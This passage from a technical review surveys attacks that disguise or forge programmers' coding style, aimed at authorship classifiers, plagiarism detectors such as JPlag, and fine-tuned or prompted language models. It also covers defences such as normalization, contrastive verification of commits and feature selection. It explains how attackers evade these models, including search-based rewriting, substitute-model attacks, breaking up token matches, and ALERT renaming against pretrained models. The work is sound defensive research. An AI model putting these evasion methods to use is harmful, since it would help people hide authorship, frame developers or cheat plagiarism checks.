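for (i = k; i > 0; i--)
    printf("%d", ans[i]);
bool a = 0;
```

An attacker changes the loop, the printing command and the Boolean value:

```cpp
i = k;
while (i > 0) {
    cout << ans[i];
    i--;
}
bool a = false;
```

Three of the 16 features matter here: `for` loops, C-style printing, and Boolean values written as words. Alice's code has one `for` loop and one `printf`, so its score is 2. FastNorm converts the loop, which lowers the score to 1, and then the printing command, which lowers it to 0. The attacker's version starts with a score of 1 because of the word `false`, and FastNorm replaces that with `0`. Both programs end up as:

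```cpp
i = k;
while (i > 0) {
    cout << ans[i];
    i--;
}
bool a = 0;
```

The classifier receives the same text in both cases, so it has to give the same answer.

FastNorm always stops, because the score is a whole number that can't fall below zero. If each rewrite lowers the score by at least 1, a program with a score of $s$ needs at most $s$ rewrites. More generally, if each rewrite lowers the score by at least a fixed amount $\epsilon$, the limit is $s/\epsilon$ rewrites.

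This argument requires every rewrite to lower the total, and one of the listed rewrites may not. Converting `for (int i = 0; ...)` to a `while` loop removes a `for`, but it also moves the declaration of `i` outside the loop. Loop variables declared outside the loop are another of the 16 features, so the total might stay the same. Counting each `for` loop twice would fix this, because FastNorm never creates new `for` loops.

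A more serious problem is that FastNorm may leave two versions of a program in different forms. Suppose Alice wrote `int i;` followed by `for (i = 0; i < n; i++)`. Under the rules as listed, FastNorm could move the declaration into the loop and then convert the loop, giving code that begins with `int i = 0;`. If an attacker has already converted the loop, there is no `for` to move the declaration into, so `int i;` and `i = 0;` remain separate statements. A classifier could respond to that difference. The proof about components covers only exact normal forms, so how well FastNorm protects a model must be tested experimentally.

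### Renaming and inlining

Quiring and colleagues' attack has 42 rewriting options, and FastNorm covers 35 of them. The other seven either inline functions (replace a call with the function's body) or copy the target author's names for functions and variables.

Wang and colleagues left out inlining because it can break a large project by removing a function that code in another file calls. That seems to me a better reason to doubt that attackers could use inlining than to leave it out of a normalizer, because nobody has to run the normalized copy. But attackers can inline functions fairly safely in contest programs, which are short, self-contained files.

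The case against normalizing names is stronger. A tool could easily replace every name with a placeholder, but names are evidence of authorship, and the group judged that normalizing them could significantly obscure who really wrote the code. The group added that an attacker may know the target's habits better than the defender does, in which case evasion is inevitable.

The guarantee therefore applies only to the listed rewrites, and only when the normal forms are exact. The 2022 paper assumes that attacker and defender know the same set of permitted rewrites, because nobody can formally evaluate a defense against an unknown set. This assumption is reasonable for a proof, but a real attacker can use any rewrite that works.

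### The test on 204 authors

Wang and colleagues used the Code Jam dataset and split from Quiring's group. They also used the same two models, the 2015 random forest and a version of DL-CAIS with long short-term memory (LSTM) units, a common recurrent network design.

Each model was tested against three attacks, all using the search method of Quiring's group. The first used only the 35 options that FastNorm covers. The second, the full attack, used all 42. The third, the adaptive attack, started from the normalized version of a file and used only the seven options that FastNorm does not cover, so FastNorm had nothing to undo. The table gives accuracy in percent.

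| Model | Unmodified code | Covered rewrites | Full attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no defense | 88.4 | 21.1 | 0.9 | 21.1 |
| LSTM, adversarial training | 76.7 | 30.8 | 25.1 | 26.2 |
| LSTM, normalized | 78.7 | 73.7 | 71.5 | 49.9 |
| Random forest, no defense | 90.4 | 13.2 | 0.8 | 10.2 |
| Random forest, normalized | 76.1 | 72.3 | 70.2 | 37.3 |

Attacks that use only rewrites that FastNorm covers lowered the normalized models' accuracy by 5.0 points for the LSTM and 3.8 for the random forest. (The paper's text puts the LSTM drop at 4.0, which doesn't match its table.) With exact normal forms, these attacks would have had no effect, so FastNorm is a close approximation on this dataset.

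The group also measured how far the full attack moved a program's feature vector, relative to the vector's length. Normalization cut the average change from 61.4% to 14.3% for the LSTM and from 21.4% to 6.8% for the random forest.

The adaptive attack did more damage to the normalized models than the full attack, even though it used only seven of the 42 options. In principle, the full attack could have found the same programs, because its options include all of FastNorm's rewrites and it could have used them to reach the normal form first. It probably spent much of its search on changes that FastNorm then reversed.

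Robust accuracy against all 42 options therefore can't exceed 49.9% for the normalized LSTM or 37.3% for the normalized random forest. The gain of as much as 70 points cited in the paper's abstract comes from the full attack. It is fairer to compare each model's lowest score in the table, and by that measure normalization raised accuracy from 0.9% to 49.9% for the LSTM and from 0.8% to 37.3% for the random forest. These are still large gains, but the normalized models are wrong at least half the time against an attacker who knows what the normalizer does.

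All of these were hiding attacks, so framing would probably succeed less often. However, the options not covered include copying the names in the victim's code, which an imitator would want most.

Normalization also lowered clean accuracy by 9.7 points for the LSTM and 14.3 for the random forest. Normalized code must still retain much of its author's style, though, since a model can pick the right author out of 204 more than three-quarters of the time.

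Horlboge and colleagues reached a similar conclusion while trying to protect programmers from attribution. In tests on 30 developers, normalizing the code hindered attribution at first, but it protected the developers less once the attribution model was trained on normalized code. Normalize-and-predict also trains its classifier on normalized code, so this result is encouraging for attribution.

### A weak opponent and a large saving in time

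The adversarially trained LSTM does poorly in the table, but its training was too limited to be a fair test of adversarial training at full strength. Because the search is so slow, Wang and colleagues started from the trained, undefended network and created new attacked programs once per pass through the data, not at every training step. For the same reason, they weakened the attack used in training, cutting the search's maximum depth from 25 to 5 and the number of random trials at each point from 50 to 10.

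After ten passes, the network was right about 60% of the time against this weakened attack and 25.1% of the time against the full-strength one. This is good evidence that training against a weak attack gives poor protection from a strong one, but it doesn't show what a longer training run with more compute would have achieved.

On a machine with 72 processor cores, training an undefended model took less than 12 hours. Normalizing the whole dataset added less than 12 more, while adversarial training added more than 20 days, even with the weakened attack. The shortcuts taken to save time are therefore understandable. Normalization is so much faster because the tool processes each file only once.

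Normalization also works with any classifier. Standard adversarial training needs a model that learns through many small updates. A random forest doesn't learn this way, so the table has no adversarially trained forest. A trainer could combine the two methods by normalizing the 35 covered options and training the LSTM against the other seven. The 2020 paper proposed such combinations but left testing them to future work.

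RoPGen is hard to compare directly with the normalized LSTM, because Li and colleagues limited the search-based attack to three rewrites. On the same dataset, the normalized LSTM did better than RoPGen's version of DL-CAIS against a less restricted attacker, but worse when there was no attack.

### Formatters and placeholders

Programmers have used simpler normalizers for decades. Formatting tools such as GNU indent and clang-format unify most layout features, as Horlboge and colleagues point out, and a tool can delete comments just as easily. When Quiring and colleagues tested a classifier that used only layout, formatting removed most of its accuracy. But the 2015 random forest hardly relies on layout, so formatting alone does little to stop an attacker.

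Replacing names with placeholders removes more, and whether that is a good idea depends on the task. An authorship model loses evidence, but a model that compares what two programs do loses very little. Software plagiarism detectors discard names for this reason. They look for shared structure between two students' programs, which makes their task closer to binary similarity than to authorship. (For compiled code, a compiler's optimizer can act as the normalizer.)

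JPlag, a widely used plagiarism detector, reduces a program to a sequence of tokens such as "variable", "loop start" and "assign". It then looks for matching runs of tokens in two programs and calculates what share of the programs the matches cover. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (Sağlam and Schmid, 2025) explains that renaming a variable has no effect because the tokens contain no names.

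JPlag ignores runs of matching tokens below a minimum length, because short matches can arise by chance. A cheater can exploit this by breaking long matches into short ones. *Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that prints a series of square roots. The cheater turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop and folds a separate increment into the print statement. With a minimum length of three tokens, no match is long enough to count, and the similarity score falls to 0%.

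### Normalization in plagiarism detectors

Token sequence normalization is a defense that runs before JPlag compares programs. It builds a graph of the dependencies between tokens, deletes tokens that don't affect the program's result, and puts the rest in a standard order that respects the dependencies. Inserting useless statements or reordering independent ones should then not affect the comparison.

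Sağlam and Schmid tested normalization on six university assignments. They disguised copies of student programs by inserting useless statements, refactoring (restructuring code without changing its behaviour), or asking GPT-4 to rewrite them. The table shows the median similarity between a disguised copy and its source, in percent, before and after normalization. A dash marks a test they didn't run.

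| Assignment | Inserted statements | Refactoring | GPT-4 rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROGpedia-19 (Java) | 10.6 → 100.0 | 18.8 → 18.8 | 54.6 → 54.7 |
| PROGpedia-56 (Java) | 19.6 → 99.7 | 18.2 → 15.5 | 66.7 → 69.4 |
| TicTacToe (Java) | 5.3 → 99.5 | 13.9 → 13.1 | 28.2 → 28.0 |
| BoardGame (Java) | 18.7 → 97.2 | 35.0 → 34.3 | – |
| Homework-1 (C++) | 19.5 → 42.8 | – | 19.7 → 15.5 |
| Homework-5 (C++) | 19.2 → 38.6 | – | 41.3 → 36.3 |

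On the Java assignments, normalization almost completely reversed the insertion of useless statements. It helped less on the C++ assignments, where a different tool inserted the statements. It did nothing useful against refactoring, which it wasn't designed to handle, or against GPT-4. The median similarity of unrelated programs changed by between −1.23 and +0.28 points, so normalization was unlikely to cause many false accusations.

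Maisch and colleagues extended normalization to refactoring with their tool Nocte. Like FastNorm, it applies rewrites repeatedly until nothing changes, but it works on a graph that combines the syntax tree with the flow of data and control. Its 14 rewrites include converting `for` loops to `while` loops, inlining variables that the program uses only once, and removing empty methods. It also deletes dead code and sorts statements. In the square-root example, Nocte converts the original and the disguised copy to the same form, so JPlag compares identical token sequences.

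Against the refactoring attack, Nocte separated copies from unrelated programs by 76 to 92 points of median similarity. Token sequence normalization again gave no improvement over plain JPlag. The attack used only kinds of refactoring that Nocte can reverse, so the result corresponds to the "covered rewrites" column for FastNorm. Maisch's group ran no equivalent of the adaptive attack. However, the group wrote the attack and the defense independently, with different technology, which makes it less likely that Nocte was merely undoing its own edits.

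Nocte processed the largest assignment, about 660,000 lines of code, in just over nine minutes on a notebook computer. It also made unrelated programs look slightly more alike on two of the four assignments, with a negligible effect on the others. A teacher who acts on similarity scores would need to allow for this.

Nocte made almost no difference against GPT-4. GPT-4 was an unreliable way to disguise a copy, since many of its versions still resembled the source and it sometimes changed the program's behaviour. But it is now an old model, and newer ones may well rewrite code more thoroughly. When Maisch's group examined the rewritten programs, they found changed loops, different algorithms and different library calls. They could add more loop rewrites to Nocte, but they consider changes of algorithm to be outside its scope. For an authorship normalizer, another reason to leave algorithms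 unchanged is that the choice of algorithm is part of a programmer's style.

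## Is it harder to imitate several kinds of evidence at once?

Combining several kinds of evidence doesn't require a list of rewrites to defend against, whereas FastNorm protects a model only from the rewrites on its list. If a model uses variable names, loops and choice of algorithm together, an imitator who copies Bob's loops but not his naming style should still fail. This helps less if an attack that beats one check usually beats the others too.

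### What agreement is worth

Suppose an analyst runs two authorship models and accuses Bob only if both name him, and an imitation attack fools each model 40% of the time. If the failures are independent, the attack fools both models 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. For any two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the joint rate is

$$P(\text{both}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures. With a correlation of 0.5, the attack fools both models 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 28% of the time. With a correlation of 1, the same forgeries fool both models, the rate is back at 40%, and the second model adds nothing.

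Requiring both models to agree also rejects more genuine code. If each model fails to recognize 10% of the files that Bob really wrote, the pair rejects 19% of them when the failures are independent and 14.5% when their correlation is 0.5. A single model with a stricter threshold would also accept fewer forgeries, so a fair test would compare the pair with a single model that rejects the same share of genuine code.

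Requiring both models to agree also makes hiding easier, because Alice can stop them from agreeing on her name by fooling either one. If she fools each model 40% of the time, she succeeds 64% of the time when their failures are independent and 52% when the failures have a correlation of 0.5. The analyst may still notice that the models disagree. Requiring agreement therefore suits someone who worries more about accusing an innocent programmer than about missing the real author.

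It is hard to make two models independent when both use the same text as input. Turning a `while` loop into a `for` loop changes both the word counts and the syntax tree. The 2015 random forest combined layout, words and syntax, yet Quiring and colleagues got it to attribute code to a chosen author in 77.3% of attempts.

In *SHIELD*, Abuhamad and colleagues attacked six methods that also extract authorship traits in various ways, and imitation succeeded at least 66% of the time. Separate success rates don't show how often the same forgery fools several models, but they limit how much requiring the models to agree can help. If 66% of a set of forgeries fool one model and 88% fool another, at least 54% fool both, however different the models are.

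An attacker can also target both models together. The 16% figure assumes that fooling one model doesn't make fooling the other more likely. An attacker who can query both would keep the rewrites that move both answers towards Bob, which would tend to raise the correlation between successes. Researchers therefore can't assume that a correlation measured on old forgeries will hold against an adaptive attack.

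### Features that experts choose

Guo and colleagues attribute the weak robustness of authorship models to dataset bias. For example, a network trained on contest code may rely on `cout`, which anyone can change. Their framework combines features through shallow neural networks, which have few layers, and uses expert knowledge to control what the networks extract. An expert who knows which habits are easy to fake can then limit how much the model relies on them.

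On average, imitation succeeded 14.3% of the time against the framework, compared with 37.8% against mainstream methods. Hiding succeeded 20.8% of the time, compared with 46.7%. The framework's clean accuracy was comparable to that of the mainstream methods, so the added resistance doesn't seem to have reduced it much.

The paper's abstract doesn't name the attacks or datasets behind these averages, so the results can't be ranked against RoPGen's, even though the average drop for imitation is similar (23.5 points against 22.8). The abstract also mentions no adaptive attack, so it's unclear whether an attacker who knew the experts' choices could work around them.

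It is a coincidence that 37.8% squared is 14.3%, the figure expected if two independent models had to agree, and it is not good evidence of independence. The published figures are averages, and requiring agreement would have made hiding easier, but hiding became harder.

Experts could choose features based on what human forgers do. *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style* (2018) describes two studies with C and C++ programmers on forging code style and detecting forgeries. The researchers listed the changes that the forgers made and used the list to suggest features for more resistant models. This should be more reliable than guessing which habits are hard to copy, but a later attacker could consult the list, which the forgers in the studies hadn't seen.

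### Distillation and tree ensembles

AuthAttLyzer, an attribution system from 2022, uses defensive distillation to try to make one model harder to attack. A "teacher" network first learns from ordinary labels, such as "Alice". It then gives every training file a soft label, such as 80% Alice, 15% Bob and 5% Carol. A second network, which the analyst uses, learns from these soft labels.

Both networks turn their raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities with the formula

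$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Training with a high $T$ makes the probabilities softer. The trainer then sets $T$ back to 1, which pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Small changes to the input now hardly affect the output, so an attacker who follows the gradient learns little about what to change.

Distillation can hide the direction of a successful attack without removing the mistake that makes the attack possible. In a summary of research on neural network robustness, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that distilled networks resist existing attacks but fail against stronger ones. Distillation's value for code is also doubtful because Quiring's search doesn't need gradients. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 might slow that search by hiding partial progress, but an attacker could search on a substitute model instead.

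York University's *Source Code Authorship Attribution (YU-SCAA-2022)* (2022) describes the accompanying dataset, which has 1,632 files from 204 authors and includes attacks made with the tool Source Code Imitator. A fixed set of attacked files can test resistance to those files, but an adaptive attacker would search for new attacks after the distillation. *AuthAttLyzer-V2* (Joshi, HajiHosseinKhani and Habibi Lashkari, 2024) reports that the first version reached up to 95% accuracy on unmodified files, which isn't evidence that the defense works.

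The second version, AuthAttLyzer-V2, extracts 54 features and classifies them with ensembles of decision trees. Twelve features describe layout, 25 describe style (such as variable names and the ratio of `for` to `while`), nine count short sequences of characters or words, and four come from the syntax tree. The other four, which are less common, are the program's function calls, memory use, running time and compiled code length.

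Joshi and colleagues compared three ways to build an ensemble. A random forest reached 67.5% accuracy. Gradient boosting, which trains the trees one after another so that each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, reached 69.7%. XGBoost, a faster version of boosting with extra protection against memorizing the training data, reached 70.8%.

Adding SHAP raised these figures to 78.4%, 75.1% and 81.2%. SHAP explains a model's answer by crediting each feature with the average difference it makes when added to every possible combination of the others. This could show an analyst, for example, that an accusation rests mostly on indentation. But explaining an answer doesn't normally change it, and the paper doesn't make clear why accuracy rose by as much as 10.9 points. Perhaps the group used SHAP to select features.

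The paper also gives the number of authors as 3,000 in some places and eight in others. The correct number must be 3,000, since there are 24,000 files and eight per author, and that makes 81.2% a respectable result. However, Joshi and colleagues didn't test the system under attack.

The trees in an ensemble all draw on the same pool of features, so they don't amount to several kinds of evidence, and one rewrite can mislead many of them at once. Quiring's search hid the author of almost every file that the 2015 forest, with its 300 trees, had attributed correctly. The normalized forest also did worse than the normalized recurrent network under the adaptive attack by Wang's group. The two models used different features, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ensemble, but it gives no sign that voting among trees protects against an adaptive attacker.

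### Learning to compare authors

If someone breaks into Bob's account and publishes code under his name, the task is verification, because the project's maintainers only need to know whether Bob wrote the change.

Ravich and Fire trained their model of Linux changes for this kind of comparison with a method called contrastive learning. Suppose a training batch contains change $i$, one other change $j$ by the same author, and several changes by other people. The loss for $i$ is

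$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, a measure of the angle between them. The loss is small when $j$ is much more similar to $i$ than the other changes are. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the model concentrates on near misses. With $\tau = 0.08$, the value that Ravich and Fire used, a stranger's change that is 0.1 more similar than another's carries about 3.5 times as much weight in the sum.

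Ravich and Fire's Linux data contained 398,505 changes by 4,474 developers, and no developer appeared in both the training and the test set. A verification model can handle new developers because it learns to compare changes rather than choose from a list of known people. The model might have learned topics instead of style, since one developer may spend years on network drivers. Ravich and Fire could reduce this risk by filling a batch with changes to the same part of the kernel, though they acknowledge that the control is imperfect.

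SCS-GAN trains two networks against each other to produce a representation of style that doesn't depend on what the program does. CLAVE uses contrastive learning on Python source files, and its reported scores are very high. OCEAN applies contrastive learning to compiled functions and is meant to detect code that an outsider has inserted into a software product.

The table shows how well several models identified pairs of Linux changes by the same developer, using the code, the message describing the change, or both. Each figure is the chance that a pair by the same developer scores higher than a pair by different developers, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. CodeSage and UniXcoder are pretrained language models for code.

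| Model | Code | Message | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCS-GAN, adapted | 0.675 | – | – |
| Short character sequences | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.828 |
| CodeSage | 0.905 | 0.915 | 0.927 |
| UniXcoder | 0.907 | 0.931 | 0.932 |

SCS-GAN may have scored low partly because it was designed for complete contest files and had to be adapted to small changes. For UniXcoder, adding the code to the message improved the score by only about 0.001. Without imitation, the two kinds of evidence overlap so much that combining them hardly helps.

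Keeping the code as evidence could still help against an imitator. Ravich and Fire point out that an attacker can copy the style of someone's messages from the public record, whereas forged code also has to work and fit the rest of the project. Their argument is plausible, but they didn't test it against targeted imitation.

### Checking an account against its own history

The detector built on these embeddings compares each new change with the same account's previous 20, averages the distances, and lists the most unusual changes first for human review. For accounts with long histories, it can also rank each distance against the account's earlier distances, which allows for developers whose work always varies a lot.

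Separate models score the message and the code. A rule that Ravich and Fire call the patch-size-gated dispatcher then chooses between the scores according to the length $\ell$ of the change in characters:

$$s = \begin{cases} s_{\text{message}} & \ell < 1{,}000 \\ \tfrac{1}{2}(s_{\text{message}} + s_{\text{code}}) & 1{,}000 \leq \ell < 6{,}000 \\ s_{\text{code}} & \ell \geq 6{,}000 \end{cases}$$

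The rule relies on the message for small changes because a few lines of code carry little style.

In one test, Ravich and Fire assigned 10% of Linux changes to the wrong developer. With false alarms on 1% of genuine changes, the detector caught 62.7% of the misattributed changes from the code alone, 77.2% from the message alone, and 73.7% with a single model that used both.

These detection rates are good, but real forgeries are much rarer than one change in ten. If one change in 10,000 were forged, the same setting would produce about 100 false alarms per forgery and miss about a quarter of forgeries. Ravich and Fire therefore recommend using the detector to order a review list, not to block changes automatically.

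The next table gives the median number of harmless changes a reviewer would read before reaching a forged one. The PHP row instead gives the number read before reaching both forgeries.

| Test | Message only | Code only | Average of both | Choice by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, small forged changes | 81 | 886 | 65 | 50 |
| Linux, forged changes of any size | 82 | 184 | 28 | 69 |
| PHP, 2021 | 605 | 13,622 | 2,305 | 274 |
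| ForceMemo, 2026 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The Linux tests covered about 60,600 changes by 20 prolific developers, with one forged change inserted per developer. When forgeries could be any size, averaging the two scores gave the lowest median, and its worst case was 251 changes, compared with 1,067 for the choice by size. This is the clearest evidence in the study that combining the scores helps. There were too few small forgeries to tell whether the average performed differently from the message alone or the choice by size. Even with the choice by size, the worst case for small forgeries was 1,843 harmless changes.

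The PHP incident shows the danger of adding weak evidence. Both forged changes were only 637 characters long, so their code provided little evidence. Including it in an average with the message raised the number of changes to read from 605, using the message alone, to 2,305.

None of these rules forces an imitator to match both the message and the code. The rule that chooses by size uses only the message for small changes, and the message is easier to copy. Averaging lets a convincing message make up for less convincing code. A rule that flagged a change whenever either part looked unusual would be harder to evade, but it would also raise more false alarms. Ravich and Fire list deliberate manipulation of a change's size among the attacks they did not model.

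### Accounts with too little history, or too much variety

In the ForceMemo campaign, attackers used stolen credentials to insert malicious code into hundreds of Python projects on GitHub. They altered existing changes, keeping the victim's name and the original date. Ravich and Fire examined 40 projects with 62 known forgeries. A typical reviewer would have read just one harmless change before reaching the forgery.

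That result covers only 28 of the 62 forgeries. The detector couldn't score the other 34 because too little of the victim's earlier work was available, sometimes because the owners had already cleaned up their projects. Ravich and Fire had also shortened the comparison from 20 earlier changes to five. With 20, they would have had to exclude nine of the 28 remaining projects. Small projects with occasional contributors may therefore get no protection.

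The detector also did badly on four accounts whose owners had uploaded large batches of mixed material or made repetitive large edits, because the malicious change was not especially unusual in those histories. A reviewer would have had to read between 30.8% and 42.0% of the list to reach it, compared with at most 13.3% for the other 24 accounts. A project could in principle identify such accounts before an attack and check their changes in other ways, such as by scanning for large encoded blocks like those in the ForceMemo code.

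As in the Linux tests, there is no sign that the real attackers copied their victims' style. The PHP attackers presented their changes as typo corrections, and the ForceMemo attackers typically used short, generic messages such as "Update README.md". The tests also did not include an attacker who gradually changes an account's style until the malicious change matches the account's recent history.

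Evidence from outside the code might be less likely to fail when stylistic evidence does, because a tool that rewrites a file can't alter how someone typed it. Horváth and colleagues mention typing rhythm, the order of edits and patterns of commit activity, but they found that researchers have studied these behavioural signals less than style. Ravich and Fire suggest adding information about code review and digital signatures. However, according to research they cite, only 2% of users sign all their changes, and a signature made with a stolen key would still look genuine.

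## Are pretrained language models harder to fool?

Most of the authorship models described so far learned about style mainly from the candidates' own files, sometimes as few as seven per person. A pretrained language model has already learned from a huge collection of programs, typically by predicting missing or upcoming words, before it receives any files by Alice or Bob.

Analysts can fine-tune or prompt a pretrained language model to analyze authorship. Fine-tuning means adding a layer that scores each candidate author and continuing to train the model on files labeled by author. With prompting, an analyst gives a general-purpose language model two programs and asks whether the same person wrote them, with no further training. Most fine-tuned models resisted simple rewrites better than PbNN, the path-based network, but an attack aimed at five of them succeeded at least two-thirds of the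 time. The main test of prompted models used only attacks designed for older classifiers.

### Fine-tuning a code model

Dipongkor and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on six datasets, which contain about 12,000 programs by 463 developers. Five of the datasets come from Code Jam and GitHub, each in a single language, and the models averaged 96% accuracy on them. The sixth, which the group collected from the programming exercise site LeetCode, has 4,753 short solutions by 198 people in six languages. It was much harder, partly because many people solve a popular exercise in nearly the same way.

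The group ran its attacks only on the LeetCode programs, because the site can check whether a rewritten solution still works. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, produced the rewrites from 28 prompts, each for one kind of change. LeetCode accepted 42% of the roughly 114,000 results. A parser then discarded copies in which GPT-4o had made the wrong change or an extra one, leaving 35,498. These were all hiding attacks, so the study doesn't show how often an imitator could make the pretrained models attribute code to a chosen victim.

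The table gives accuracy and attack success in percent. The last column covers only programs that all the language models had attributed correctly, so that each model is tested on the same programs. The group reports no such figure for PbNN or Code Llama.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Attack success, shared programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PbNN | – | 32 | 42.2 | – |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 60 | 17.8 | 13.4 |
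| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | 66 | 15.7 | 11.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 66 | 17.9 | 11.8 |
| ContraBERT_G | 125 million | 66 | 16.6 | 11.2 |
| UniXcoder | 223 million | 68 | 25.4 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 74 | 28.7 | 19.2 |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 69 | 56.6 | – |

Six of the seven were harder to fool than PbNN, whose exact figure was 42.18%, and all seven were far more accurate before any rewriting. The two columns together imply that ContraBERT_C would still identify the right author of roughly 56% of LeetCode solutions after one of these rewrites, compared with about 19% for PbNN.

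These rates are for one rewrite chosen without looking at the model, but an attacker who can query the model may try several. Each program had almost nine valid rewrites on average. If each rewrite fooled the model 16% of the time and the outcomes were independent, at least one of nine would succeed 79% of the time. Outcomes for the same program are surely correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 16%.

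Code Llama is the exception, and it is also the only model that Dipongkor's group could not fully fine-tune, because its 7 billion parameters did not fit in the available memory. The group instead used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, here equal to 0.24% of the model. The group suggests that this may explain the weak result. That is possible, but the group had no fully fine-tuned Code Llama for comparison, and among the other six models the larger ones were also easier to fool. The group also reports that PbNN did worst against every category of rewrite, which is hard to reconcile with Code Llama's higher total unless the two models were tested on very different mixtures of rewrites.

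### What the models rely on

To explain the differences, Dipongkor's group used integrated gradients, a method that scores how much each piece of the input contributed to a model's answer. They sorted the pieces into 14 categories, such as comments, operators and keywords. The four smallest language models relied on many categories. UniXcoder relied heavily on identifiers (the names of variables and functions), Code Llama on keywords, and PbNN on comments and preprocessor lines such as `#include`.

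Deleting the comments removes one of PbNN's two main sources of evidence, while CodeBERT can still use statements and operators. The group concludes that robustness depends on which features a model uses, not just on its size.

The explanation makes sense for a narrow change like deleting comments, but the median rewrite altered 11 of the 14 categories, leaving few unchanged features for a model to use. Model size is also hard to rule out, because all the small language models spread their reliance across many features and all the larger ones concentrated it on a few. Only PbNN separates the two explanations, and it is a different kind of network. A better test would train two versions of one model, one relying on few features and the other on many, and then attack both.

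Three groups of rewrites did the most damage:

- swapping `for` and `while` loops
- changing functions, for example by reordering their parameters or moving some statements into a new function
- deleting comments or unused code, or adding statements that print a variable's value

The third group altered the most lines and fooled the models most often. Quiring and colleagues' search, by contrast, usually hid an author by changing fewer than five lines. An attacker seems to need large changes unless they can use the model's outputs to find small ones that work.

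### Contrastive pretraining

ContraBERT_C and ContraBERT_G are CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT with an extra stage of pretraining. In this stage, a tool makes altered copies of a program by renaming variables and functions, reordering statements or inserting code that never runs. Contrastive learning then teaches the model to give similar embeddings to each matching pair, which is a program and its altered copy. Ravich and Fire's matching pairs were instead two changes by the same developer.

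The extra stage lowered attack success by 2.1 points for CodeBERT and 1.3 for GraphCodeBERT. On the shared programs, the reductions were 2.4 and 0.6 points. Dipongkor's group reports a much larger benefit against variable renaming and statement reordering, which were among the changes used in pretraining. RoPGen likewise protected mostly against the kind of rewriting used in training.

There is little sign that learning to ignore names made the models worse at recognizing authors. On LeetCode, CodeBERT's accuracy rose from 60% to 66% with the extra stage, while GraphCodeBERT's stayed at 66%. On Code Jam C++, CodeBERT's fell from 98% to 94%, but that test used only 160 files. Dipongkor's group proposes, but hasn't tested, a version of contrastive pretraining for authorship in which the matching pairs would be rewrites that keep the author's style.

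### An attack aimed at the model

The group also tried ALERT, an older attack that only renames variables. ALERT uses the pretrained model underneath the classifier to suggest natural-looking names, and starts with the variables that most affect the classifier's confidence. It fooled the five smaller language models between 67% and 80% of the time, compared with between 18% and 25% when GPT-4o renamed variables without such guidance.

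This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study that pretraining doesn't make a model hard to fool. Both attacks made the same kind of change, but the one that used information about the model was more than three times as successful. The five models included both versions of ContraBERT, whose pretraining had specifically covered renaming.

Dipongkor's group considers ALERT unrealistic because a deployed classifier would normally run on a remote server and return only its answers. ALERT also doesn't work on DeepSeek-Coder or Code Llama, which were not pretrained to fill in missing words. But anyone can download CodeBERT and the other four base models, so an attacker who guessed which one a service used could fine-tune a substitute. When Quiring and colleagues attacked the 2015 random forest through a substitute, 52% of their imitations fooled the real model. An attacker with a good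 guess might therefore beat the GPT-4o figures by a wide margin.

### Asking a general-purpose model

*I Can Find You in Seconds!* tested eight general-purpose models with three prompts. The simple prompt only asked whether the same person had written two programs. The detailed prompt also told the model to consider layout, words and syntax, and the long one listed ten kinds of evidence, such as error handling and comments. The two best were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 models that are now old.

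On 200 unmodified pairs of Code Jam programs in C++, half of them by the same author, these two models were right between 81.5% and 89% of the time. The researchers tested each attack on 200 pairs, each with one rewritten program. In 100 pairs, Alice's program had been disguised as someone else's, and the model should still have matched it to her other work. In the other 100, someone else's program had been rewritten to imitate Alice's style, and the model should have rejected the match.

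The table shows mistakes per 100 pairs. "Search" is the attack by Quiring's group, and "profile" is the attack Li's group introduced with RoPGen.

| Model and prompt | Same author missed: unmodified | Search | Profile | False match: unmodified | Search | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple | 16 | 68 | 69 | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, detailed | 21 | 72 | 81 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4o, long | 6 | 44 | 56 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
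| Gemini 1.5 Pro, simple | 33 | 83 | 87 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, detailed | 12 | 87 | 88 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, long | 11 | 68 | 82 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

Hiding worked very well. Even in the best case, GPT-4o with the long prompt missed 44 of 100 disguised programs, up from 6 without the disguise. Imitation hardly worked, as false matches rose by at most five per 100 for GPT-4o and stayed the same or fell for Gemini.

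That is reassuring for anyone worried about framing, but it is partly because the models became very reluctant to declare a match. With the detailed prompt, Gemini answered "same author" for only 15 of the 200 pairs under the profile-based attack. Resisting imitation is not enough to make a model useful, since a model that always answered "different" would never be fooled by an imitation.

Overall accuracy under attack was between 53.5% and 65.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The study concludes that these models are more resilient at baseline than traditional ones, citing an attack success rate of 34.5% for GPT-4o at its best and published rates of 77.3% to 94.8% for older classifiers. But the 34.5% is an average across hiding and imitation attacks, and the older classifiers had to choose among as many as 204 authors instead of answering yes or no.

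### Warning the model

In each prompt, the researchers also warned the model that someone might have modified the code to disguise its style, and told it to focus on traits that stay consistent despite such changes.

Against the search-based attack, the warning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 60% to 65% with the simple prompt, from 60.5% to 63% with the detailed one, and from 65.5% to 70% with the long one. The last gain is nine more correct answers out of 200, so some of it could be due to chance. With the long prompt and the warning, GPT-4o still missed 41 of 100 disguised programs and accepted 19 of 100 imitations.

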